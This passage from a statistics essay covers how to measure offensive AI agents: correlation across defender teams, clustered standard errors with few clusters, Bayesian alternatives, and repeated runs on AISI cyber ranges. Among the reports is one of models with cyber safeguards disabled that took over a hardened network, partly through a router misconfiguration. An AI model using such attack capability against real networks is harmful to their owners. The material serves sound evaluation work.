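An estimate of ρ from a handful of teams would be poor. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* reports a warning from the statisticians Donner and Klar against relying on a value from fewer than about 40 clusters. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* points out that pilot studies have the same weakness. The evaluator also needs at least two runs against some of the teams, because a single run against each can't distinguish a strong team from a lucky one. The evaluator therefore can't estimate ρ from the design with 40 teams and one run each, but doesn't need to, because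 that design's effect is 1 whatever ρ is.

So evaluators with only one defender team have to take a value from elsewhere. Medical trialists do this routinely, with mixed rigour. Among the British trials listed in *A hybrid approach to comparing parallel-group and stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials*, the assumed values range from 0.002 to 0.4, and one group of researchers justified their value only by saying it was common in that kind of trial.

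Most values of ρ in medical studies are small. The median ρ was 0.01 for the 17 studies in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*. In *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, Littenberg and MacLean (2006) found a median of 0.0185 for 112 variables across 73 practices. But ρ was 0.288 for whether a patient had recently had a creatinine test, which depends on how the practice works. Whether an attack succeeds also depends heavily on what the defenders do, so the value for creatinine testing is probably a better guide than the median.

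Tests of AI models, with tasks as the clusters, give higher values of ρ. Zhou and colleagues found 0.59 to 0.95 on coding problems. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of problems that need reasoning and tools, and found 0.304 to 0.774. On the hardest GAIA questions, ρ was 0.304 for a version of GPT-4o and 0.629 for one of GPT-5, so a value borrowed from one agent may be wrong for another, even on the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a standard error formula that treats all the answers as independent. With 64 runs per question and ρ between 0.304 and 0.774, the resulting standard error would be roughly 4.5 to 7 times too small for a claim about new questions.

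The closest figure from offensive security comes from *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study in which agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. In two identical rounds, they reproduced 56 and 52 flaws, including 11 only in the first round and 7 only in the second. If agents reproduce a flaw with probability θ, two runs on it disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so halving the 18% disagreement gives a variance between runs on the same flaw of 0.09. The total variance is about 0.25, which implies a ρ of about 0.64. A third attempt at the 37 flaws that neither round had reproduced produced only one more success. Unlike kernel flaws, defender teams watch for intruders and respond to them, and they may differ from one another by more or less than the flaws do.

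Balassone and colleagues' all-or-nothing results would give an estimate of 1, but from just two clusters, which are networks rather than teams.

None of these values settles what ρ is for defender teams, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a range of values, as a sensitivity analysis. An evaluator can also start with a claim and calculate which values of ρ would support it. Suppose the claim is that the agent's average success rate exceeds 25%, based on 20 successes in 40 runs against one team. The lower end of the 95% interval stays above 25% only if ρ is below about 0.04. That would mean that the agent's true success rates against different teams typically lie within about 10 percentage points of the average. Someone who knows how security teams differ can at least argue about whether that is plausible.

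Narrowing the claim to teams with the same detection product and network layout and similar staffing can raise the ceiling, because those teams should vary less than all corporate teams do, which should lower ρ. Rutterford and colleagues warn that for outcomes of 0 or 1, the between-cluster variance also depends on the overall success rate. This is a reason not to take ρ from a test where the agent usually wins and use it for one where the agent rarely does.

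### Two models against the same team

Comparing two models on the same teams removes part of the problem. Let δ_i be the gap between the true success rates of models A and B against team i. If each model attacks each of k teams m times, the variance of the average gap is

Var(gap) = [ Var(δ) + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/m ] / k

where σ_wA² and σ_wB² are the within-run variances of the two models. If the models' success rates vary equally across teams, with variance σ_b² and a correlation of r between them, then

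Var(δ) = 2σ_b²(1 − r)

At r = 1 the team effect cancels completely, and at r = 0.5 half of its contribution to the variance remains. The remainder is the model-by-defender interaction, meaning that a team may be strong against one model and weak against the other.

In the earlier example, A led B by 30 points after 40 runs each against one team, with a standard error of about 11 points. If each model's between-defender variance is 0.075 (ρ = 0.3 at a 50% success rate), the standard error for a claim about other teams is about 29 points when r = 0.5 and 16 when r = 0.9. A's lead is statistically significant only if r exceeds about 0.92. An evaluator can't estimate r from one team either.

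On question-and-answer benchmarks, pairing often works well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and separated prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. With pairing, data noise was typically smaller than prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large in one comparison of models trained from the same starting point, so most of the uncertainty in that comparison was the kind that repeated runs reduce.

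Wang suggests that the results are so uniform because language models are trained on similar data by similar methods. The same defenders may therefore be hard for two versions of one company's model. This is less certain for agents with different tools.

The only estimate of this interaction for cyber agents comes from a small pilot. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four models on two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant, and scored how safely each model behaved. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance in those scores, differences between scenarios for 2.8%, and the model-by-scenario interaction for 22.2%. The scenario variance, which cancels in a paired comparison, was thus about an eighth of the interaction variance, which does not cancel.

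These percentages come from eight runs, one for each model on each target, so the interaction figure includes chance variation between runs. They also measure safety, not successful intrusion, and neither target had defenders. Ho's counts of the flaws each model found still illustrate what an interaction can look like. A test on the website alone would have put GPT-5.1 Codex Mini slightly ahead, since it found 8 of the 11 known flaws and Claude Haiku found 7. On the water plant, Haiku found 8 of 10 and the GPT model only 2.

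Using more teams reduces the error from both the interaction and the luck. If both models face the same eight teams, with five runs per model against each team and r = 0.5, the gap between the models has a standard error of about 13 points. The standard error would be about 17 points if each model faced a separate group of eight teams.

### Runs that share a team, a range and a day

Runs can also share a range, a day or an outside service, and any of these can make their outcomes correlated. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server setup 100 times each. All of Claude Sonnet 4's runs took place over about seven hours, during which Anthropic's service became overloaded, and failed requests cut short 39 of them. The model's success rate on one task, a database attack called SQL injection,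 fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50.

Erdem reports an overall rate of 69%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 77%, calculated as if the runs were independent. The rate in the first half lies outside that interval. A hundred runs on another night could easily have produced a different rate, and more runs during the same outage would not have revealed this. Erdem traced the failures in the logs and reported the decline, so readers can tell that the service was responsible. The other three models showed no such decline.

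When several kinds of cluster matter, each has its own variance, and only more clusters of that kind reduce it. If an evaluator spreads N runs evenly over the teams, the ranges and the days, and the effects simply add, then

Var = σ_team²/k_team + σ_range²/k_range + σ_day²/k_day + σ_rest²/N

Each k is the number of different teams, ranges or days, and the last term is the variance due to luck in individual runs. Suppose teams account for 20% of the total variance, ranges for 20%, days for 5% and luck for the remaining 55%. Forty runs by one agent against eight teams, all on one range over four days, are worth about 4 independent trials. Using 40 teams on the same range raises this only to 4.3, because the range term does not change. Spreading the runs over four ranges with the original eight teams raises it from 4 to 9.9.

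Researchers can also divide variance among nested clusters. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, groups its tasks into categories, subcategories, templates and individual instances. Depending on the agent, instances accounted for 33% to 86% of the variance in scores. Task details and the model's random choices both changed from one instance to the next, so the analysis could not separate their effects. Security tests have the same problem if the evaluator changes the team and the range together.

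That may not matter for a claim about real companies, because each company's team usually defends its own network. The company is then the cluster, and ρ includes the differences between teams and between networks. It does matter when several teams take turns defending one purpose-built range. Their results may show how much teams differ on that network, but the sample still contains only one range, however many teams are tested.

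## Clustered standard errors and why they fail with one or a few defenders

Clustered standard errors estimate the effect of clustering from the results themselves. Unlike the effective sample size, they don't require a value for ρ, which an evaluator with one defender team has to take from elsewhere. They also don't assume that all runs against a team are equally correlated. They work well with many teams, but with a handful they usually understate the uncertainty, and with one team the basic formula gives a standard error of zero.

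### How the formula works

Suppose an agent attacks five defender teams eight times each and succeeds 8, 7, 4, 1 and 0 times. The overall success rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, so each success is 0.5 above the average and each failure is 0.5 below it.

To get the naive standard error, the analyst squares these 40 deviations, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. Each square is 0.25, so they add up to 10, and √(10/1,600) is about 7.9 percentage points. For the clustered standard error, the analyst adds up the deviations within each team first, and squares only the five totals:

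| Team | Successes in 8 runs | Sum of deviations | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +4 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | +3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 50, and √(50/1,600) is about 17.7 points, more than twice the naive figure. If s_ic is the result of run i against team c, and s̄ is the overall average, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

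The order matters because squaring a total multiplies each run's deviation by that of every other run against the same team. If the runs are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. If the runs tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. The formula leaves out products of runs against different teams, so it is valid only if results are independent across teams.

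*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes clustered standard errors as routine in much of economics. One reason to use them is that conventional standard errors can perform very badly. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) took real data on women's wages in US states over many years, invented laws at random, and estimated the "effect" of each. Since the laws were invented, about 5% of the effects should have been significant at the 5% level. With conventional standard errors, up to 45% were, because a state's wages in one year resemble its wages in the next, much as one run against a defender team resembles another.

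### Miller's version for language models

Miller brought the formula to language-model evaluation in 2024, for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM contains the same mathematics questions translated into many languages. Miller's formula starts from the naive standard error and adds the cross products:

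SE_clustered = √[ SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Miller compared the two standard errors on results from Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE, in points | Clustered SE, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

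A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, clustering hardly mattered.

Miller describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale that runs from the naive standard error, when results within a cluster are unrelated, to the standard error from one observation per cluster, when they are identical. That description fits these benchmarks, which have hundreds of clusters. But for 40 runs against one team, the formula gives a standard error of zero, not the very wide interval an evaluator might expect if the runs counted, at worst, as one observation.

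### One team gives a standard error of zero

If six of ten runs against one team succeed, the six successes each deviate from the 60% average by +0.4 and the four failures by −0.6, so the deviations sum to 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The basic formula squares this sum, giving a standard error of zero. This happens whatever the results are, because deviations from an average always sum to zero, and with a single team the overall average is that team's own average.

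Miller's version gives a small positive number instead, because of a mismatch between its two parts. The naive part divides the sum of squared deviations by n(n − 1), a standard adjustment for having estimated the average from the same data. The part with the cross products divides by n². With one cluster, the cross products add up to exactly minus the sum of squared deviations, which here is 2.4, so

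SE² = 2.4/(10 × 9) − 2.4/10² ≈ 0.0267 − 0.0240 = 0.0027

With one cluster, Miller's formula gives the naive standard error divided by √n. In this example, that is about 5 points, compared with a naive standard error of 16. An analyst who trusted the smaller figure would report 60% ± 10 points, but even the naive interval for this one team is 60% ± 32 points.

More runs against the same defender make the problem worse. For 20 successes in 40 runs, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 8, and for 200 in 400 it gives about 0.1. These figures are left over from the mismatch between n − 1 and n and don't estimate anything. But they look very precise, especially when the data contain no information about other defenders.

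Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same clustered questions has no such leftover. In the earlier example, model A led model B by 30 points after 40 runs each against one team. An analyst who paired the runs and clustered by team would get a standard error of exactly zero for that lead.

Other software handles a single cluster differently. The version most common in economics, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₁, multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and by a second factor that equals 1 for a simple average. With one cluster, this requires dividing by zero, so the formula correctly gives no answer. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library for analysing language-model evaluations that uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and records how much the average varies. Its clustered version correctly draws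 whole clusters, but with only one cluster, every new sample is identical to the original and the interval has zero width.

Clustering by day of attack instead of by team avoids the zero standard error but leaves out differences between teams. Forty runs over ten days give ten clusters, but the resulting standard error covers only differences between days for this one team. MacKinnon and colleagues use invented regressors, much like the placebo laws, to show that if the correlation extends across coarse groups, clustering by finer groups inside them produces too many false positives.

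Clustering by both team and range also fails when a study tests several teams on one range. The usual two-way formula adds the variance clustered by team to the variance clustered by range, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of the two to avoid double counting. With one range, the range variance is zero for the reason above, and the combinations are the same as the teams, so the formula subtracts the team variance from itself. The estimated variance is therefore zero, even when clustering by team alone gives a positive estimate.

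Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. If evaluators also reported the number of defender teams, readers could at least see when a test used only one.

### Five teams and three intervals

With five teams the clustered standard error is no longer meaningless, but the choice of method still matters a great deal. The results of 8, 7, 4, 1 and 0 successes give three different 95% intervals:

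| Method | Standard error, in points | Cut-off | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, 40 independent runs | 7.9 | 1.96 | 50% ± 16 |
| Basic clustered formula | 17.7 | 1.96 | 50% ± 35 |
| Averages of the five teams | 19.8 | 2.78 | 50% ± 55 |

For the last row, the analyst reduces each team to its success rate (100%, 87.5%, 50%, 12.5% and 0%) and treats these five numbers as the whole data set. Their standard deviation is 44.2 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 19.8 points. The interval runs from −5% to 105%, so it covers every possible success rate.

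The second and third rows differ for two reasons. First, the basic clustered formula is biased downwards. It measures how far the teams lie from their own average, which is always closer to them than the true average is. With equal numbers of runs per team, the estimated variance is too small by a fraction 1/G on average, or 20% for five teams and 100% for one. The factor G/(G − 1) in CV₁ removes this bias and raises the standard error from 17.7 to 19.8. Pesaran and Xie (2026) proved in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that in more general regressions the bias of the standard estimators, relative to the true variance, also shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

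The second difference is the cut-off, the number by which the standard error is multiplied. A standard error calculated from five numbers is very uncertain. Sometimes the five teams happen to be alike, and the interval comes out much too short. The t distribution allows for this with a cut-off larger than 1.96. Its size depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of teams minus one. Pesaran and Xie stress that the cut-off must be corrected as well as the bias.

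If the team averages follow a normal distribution, it is possible to calculate how often the basic clustered formula with a cut-off of 1.96 produces an interval that contains the true average. Statisticians call this proportion the coverage:

| Teams | Coverage of the supposed 95% interval | Correct cut-off from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | none |
| 2 | 60% | 12.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
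| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.02 |

The number of runs per team does not appear in the table, because extra runs don't improve the coverage.

With two teams, the correct cut-off is so large that the interval is nearly always too wide to be useful. If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs against one team and 8 of 20 against the other, the interval is 50% plus or minus 127 percentage points, even though the teams look fairly similar. To get a margin of 20 points, the two success rates would have to be within about 3 points of each other, which could easily happen by luck.

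Simulated medical trials closely match this arithmetic. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, generated 50,000 data sets per scenario in which a treatment had no effect, and counted how often each method found one. With three clusters per treatment, generalised estimating equations, a regression method that relies on clustered standard errors, gave false positives 18.5% of the time, as the calculation behind the table predicts. The rate was the same for clusters of five patients and clusters of 100, and it was still about 6% with 70 clusters in total. Analysing cluster averages, or adding a suitable small-sample correction, kept the rate below 5.2% in every scenario.

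They also reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion policies, with 936 patients in six clusters, three for each policy. The stricter policy saved an estimated 0.7 units of blood per patient under every method. Ignoring the clusters gave a p-value below 0.001. Generalised estimating equations gave 0.01 without a correction and 0.15 with one, and the analysis of cluster averages gave 0.12. The estimated ρ was only 0.01, which shows that a small ρ does not prevent misleadingly small p-values when clusters are large and few. Of 99 published trials that Kahan and colleagues reviewed, 64 were at risk of an inflated false-positive rate, mostly because the researchers had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no correction.

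MacKinnon and colleagues reject the idea of a safe number of clusters, including the common rule of thumb of 40. CV₁ with a t cut-off is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 in unfavourable ones. It performs worst when one cluster dominates. In one simulation with half the observations in a single cluster, the false-positive rate approached 50% as the number of clusters rose to 201. An evaluator who attacks an in-house team hundreds of times and a few outside teams five times each has much the same problem.

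### Corrections for a small number of teams

The simplest remedy is to analyze team averages, as in the last row of the five-team example. This needs no special software and makes it clear that the sample size is five. Bertrand and colleagues tested a comparable method, which collapses each state's many years into one period before the law and one after. They found that it worked well even with few states, while two more complex corrections needed a moderate number.

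The method assumes that the teams are independent and that their averages are roughly normal. The second assumption is doubtful for cyberattacks, where an agent may beat some teams every time and others never. Suppose it always beats 20% of teams and never beats the rest. An evaluator who picks five teams at random then has a 33% chance of seeing no successes. In that case, the five averages are all zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap fail in the same way, because they also rely on differences between teams. A safer method when every average is zero is to count each team as a single trial and use the equation behind the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 45% for five teams.

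When teams have unequal numbers of runs, analysts need a more elaborate estimator, CR2, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₂. It adjusts each team's deviations to account for that team's own effect on the overall average, and the adjustment is larger for teams with more runs. Analysts usually combine CR2 with a Satterthwaite approximation, which estimates the standard error's degrees of freedom. When every team has the same number of runs, CR2 gives the same result for a simple average as the analysis of team averages, 19.8 points with 4 degrees of freedom.

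The correction matters when one team supplies most of the data. In the earlier example with 26 runs against one team and two against each of seven others, counting eight teams gives 7 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 2.4. The simplest form of the Satterthwaite calculation gives about 2.1 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of about 4.2. This form assumes that the runs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but analysts cluster because they doubt that assumption. Another version first estimates a common correlation within clusters, but with few teams that estimate is poor too.

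MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for nearly all clustered regressions, at least as a check. To test whether the agent's average success rate is 25%, for example, the analyst calculates each run's deviation from 25%. For each team, the analyst then either flips the sign of all the deviations or leaves them all unchanged, with equal probability. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the test statistic tends to be when the hypothesis is true. Because all the runs against one team keep or change sign together, the method preserves any correlation among them. The version with only these two options assumes that a team's deviation is as likely to be positive as negative.

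With five teams, there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to flip the signs, and flipping all of them gives a test statistic of the same size as flipping none. If the analyst counts ties, as a strictly valid test must, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%. The test then never rejects any hypothesis about the average at the 5% level, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 100%. Webb's variant uses six possible multipliers instead of two, which raises the number of combinations to 7,776 and largely removes this limit, but the data still come from only five teams.

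### One team with the new product

The single-cluster problem returns in comparisons of detection products, even when the test includes many teams. Suppose one company installs a new product, thirty companies keep an old one, and an agent attacks each company the same number of times. The estimate for the new product is one company's average, so that company's runs again deviate from it by a total of zero. The clustered formula therefore assigns no uncertainty to that company, although it contributes nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison.

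MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error in such cases can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. If all companies vary equally, the factor is about 3.3 with ten companies on the old product and 5.6 with thirty. Adding companies to the comparison group therefore makes the reported result more misleading. The wild cluster bootstrap errs in the other direction and may almost never find an effect, even when there is one.

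Having two companies with the new product (two treated clusters) is only slightly better than having one. In simulations by Pesaran and Xie, test results were less reliable with two treated clusters, and adding untreated clusters made little difference. When the treatment's effect varied widely between clusters, no method they tried could detect it. Their bias correction can produce a negative variance estimate with only two or four treated clusters.

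A test with one company per product has the same design as the Thai depression study that Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues criticised. *An Evaluation of Analysis Options for the One-Group-Per-Condition Design* (Varnell, Murray and Baker, 2001) examined ways to analyse such studies. The commentary *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake* cites it as a strong warning against the design. If ρ is 0.3 and an agent attacks each company 40 times, a test that treats the attacks as independent would find a significant difference between two equally good products about 58% of the time.

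Randomisation inference runs into the same difficulty, even though it uses no formula for a standard error. The analyst lists every way the products could have been randomly assigned to the companies and counts how many would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. Bertrand and colleagues recommend the technique because it works at any sample size. But with two companies there are only two possible assignments, and they give the same gap with opposite signs, so the two-sided p-value is always 100%. With three companies per product, there are 20 assignments and the smallest possible p-value is 10%. A test needs at least four companies per product to reach 5%, which gives 70 assignments and a minimum of about 3%. The method also requires that someone actually assigned the products at random.

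### Using a prior when teams are few

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators with small data sets should use Bayesian models instead of these approximations. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The resulting 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right.

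Their model for clustered questions is hierarchical, meaning that it has one level for the clusters and another for the results within them. With defender teams in place of groups of questions, it is:

- The average success rate across teams, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.
- A number d, drawn from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, sets how similar the teams are.
- Each team's own success rate comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, and each run succeeds with that probability.

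A large d means that all teams have rates close to θ. In this model ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so choosing a prior for d also determines the prior for ρ. To fit the model, a computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and gives more weight to the pairs that make the observed results more likely.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 data sets for each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions and small data sets, neither the naive interval nor Miller's clustered interval achieved its stated coverage. Only the hierarchical model's interval achieved it across the range of sizes.

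This is good evidence against the clustered formula in small samples, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian alternative, because the simulated data came from the same model that the Bayesian analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions for θ, including fixed values, and the hierarchical intervals still did well. These checks changed the average success rate but kept the assumption about how much clusters differ, which is the most important assumption for a test with few defender teams.

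Applied to the five teams with 8, 7, 4, 1 and 0 successes, the hierarchical model gives a 95% credible interval of roughly 22% to 78%, which is much more useful than the t interval of −5% to 105%. The t interval doesn't account for the fact that success rates must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits how much teams can differ. Bowyer and colleagues similarly criticize t intervals for comparing two models, which had better coverage than the usual intervals but were too wide to be useful with very small samples. The hierarchical model also gives a sensible answer when every team has the same result, where the other methods report no uncertainty. Its interval is narrower partly because it assumes more, so an evaluator should check whether the interval changes much under a different prior for d.

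With only one team, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior. For 20 successes in 40 runs, the same model gives an interval of about 11% to 89%, and 4,000 runs at the same success rate would hardly change it. Under the Gamma(1, 1) prior, ρ has a median of 0.59 and only a 10% chance of being below 0.3, so the analysis starts by assuming that teams differ a lot. Fixing ρ at 0.05 instead would give an interval of roughly 25% to 75% from the same 40 runs.

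The runs against that team provide almost no basis for choosing between the two intervals. But the Bayesian analysis has the advantage of an explicit assumption about other teams, which readers can dispute.

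## Repeated runs on fixed ranges without defenders

Many published tests of AI attackers have no defender team. The agent attacks the same range in every run, so the range is the cluster instead of the team.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute (AISI) range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Neither range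 had active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert.

Every run on a range has the same network, the same flaws and the same starting point. The token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write, sometimes differs. AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten times each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so there is much less evidence about what it can do with a large budget.

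Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 runs and never completed Cooling Tower. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The usual standard error is unreliable with only ten runs. An exact 95% interval instead uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. The lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have that probability. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%.

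The intervals overlap a lot, but the difference could still be significant, so it is better to test it directly. Under Fisher's exact test, if the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the two checkpoints would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time. Completions on The Last Ones alone are therefore not enough to show that one checkpoint is stronger, although the newer one's success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that it is.

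More runs would help here, because the run is the experimental unit for comparing two models on one range. If the checkpoints' true success rates were 30% and 60%, about 42 runs per checkpoint would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Ten runs per model are also too few to show that two models are equally good. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with 2 successes in 10 against 3 in 10, though AISI's later post gives GPT-5.5 3 in 10. The 10-percentage-point gap in the results gentic.news reported has a margin of error of about 38 points, so the models could be equally good or one could be far better than the other.

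AISI is cautious about generalising from so few ranges. When it had only two, it left them out of its estimates of models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts would take. It based those estimates on its much larger set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. In its study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, AISI also treated the range comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

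That study also shows that a model's ranking can depend on the target. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI regards as a weaker model for hacking, perhaps because a range demands long-term planning, unlike a short task. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, which makes a quirk of The Last Ones a less likely explanation.

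### Steps within a run

AISI also counts how many steps each run completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Unlike a pass or fail result, this count distinguishes a run that stops at the first step from one that nearly finishes. But an analyst could mistake ten runs of 32 steps for 320 trials.

On that basis, Mythos Preview's average would have a standard error of about 0.8 steps. The published results show that this is far too small. Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 17.7 for the overall average to be 22. Even if those seven had all stopped at the same point, the standard deviation across the ten runs would be 6.9 steps, and the standard error would be 6.9/√10, or about 2.2. Any variation among the seven would make both figures larger.

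With 320 supposed trials per model, the six-step gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is nearly five standard errors, which looks conclusive. If the analyst instead treats each run as one observation, and Opus 4.6's runs varied as much as the minimum for Mythos Preview, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

Steps in the same run are correlated because an agent must complete each step before attempting the next. An agent that gets stuck at step 11 also scores zero on the next 21 steps without attempting them. Those zeros are one failure counted many times, and they don't show whether the agent could have completed the later steps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower's network, so AISI warned that its failure on that range did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

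The number of steps also depends on how the designers divided the attack. If they had split one step into four, the range would have 35 steps, and the same ten runs would produce 350 "trials". Because steps are nested within runs, the simplest correct analysis is to give each run one score, such as the number of steps completed, and calculate the standard error from the ten scores. That standard error still applies only to this range, because all ten runs used the same network.

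### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building and securing it. In its earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find, but according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls and no planted route.

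Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the company's accounts and permissions are divided among three separate systems, one each for the corporate, management and research networks. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The agent starts on a machine with hacking tools and network access but no login for the company's systems. It must obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network.

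GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so it wasn't testing the versions that OpenAI offers to the public.

For GPT-6.2 Astra's exact interval, the equation is the same as for a string of failures, with successes in their place and 2.5% at each end of the interval:

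p¹² = 0.025

The solution is about 74%, so the interval for the model's success rate runs from 74% to 100%. It applies to this cyber range with the same starting point, settings and budget. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, the lower limit is 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower that limit to 62%.

Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the agent. In a larger test, excluding interrupted runs could bias the results, since a slow run has more time to be interrupted by a fault than a quick one. If slow runs are also less likely to succeed, the success rate will look too high.

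The gap between the generations is too large to be luck. Even three failures in three runs would give a p-value of about 0.2% on Fisher's exact test when compared with 12 successes in 12 runs. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The difference has therefore been shown only for this network and the conditions AISI chose.

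Both Astra models succeeded every time, so completion rates can't distinguish them. Speed and cost are more informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator could compare the two sets of times run by run, although the result would again apply only to Zero Energy.

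Constantin also reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours and the quickest took more than five, for a total of at least 124 hours. Four days contain only 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped, probably on separate copies of the range. AISI built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises this kind of concurrent deployment.

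Giving each run its own copy of the range stops one run from affecting another. This is a risk on a shared target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model taking advantage of progress another model had already made. But any mistake in the original range will be in every copy.

### A router mistake that every run shared

Zero Energy had a misconfigured router. AISI expected agents to break into the company's externally accessible machines first and use them to reach the internal network, but the router let an agent send traffic that appeared to come from inside. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, the agent could then reach protected internal services directly from its starting machine.

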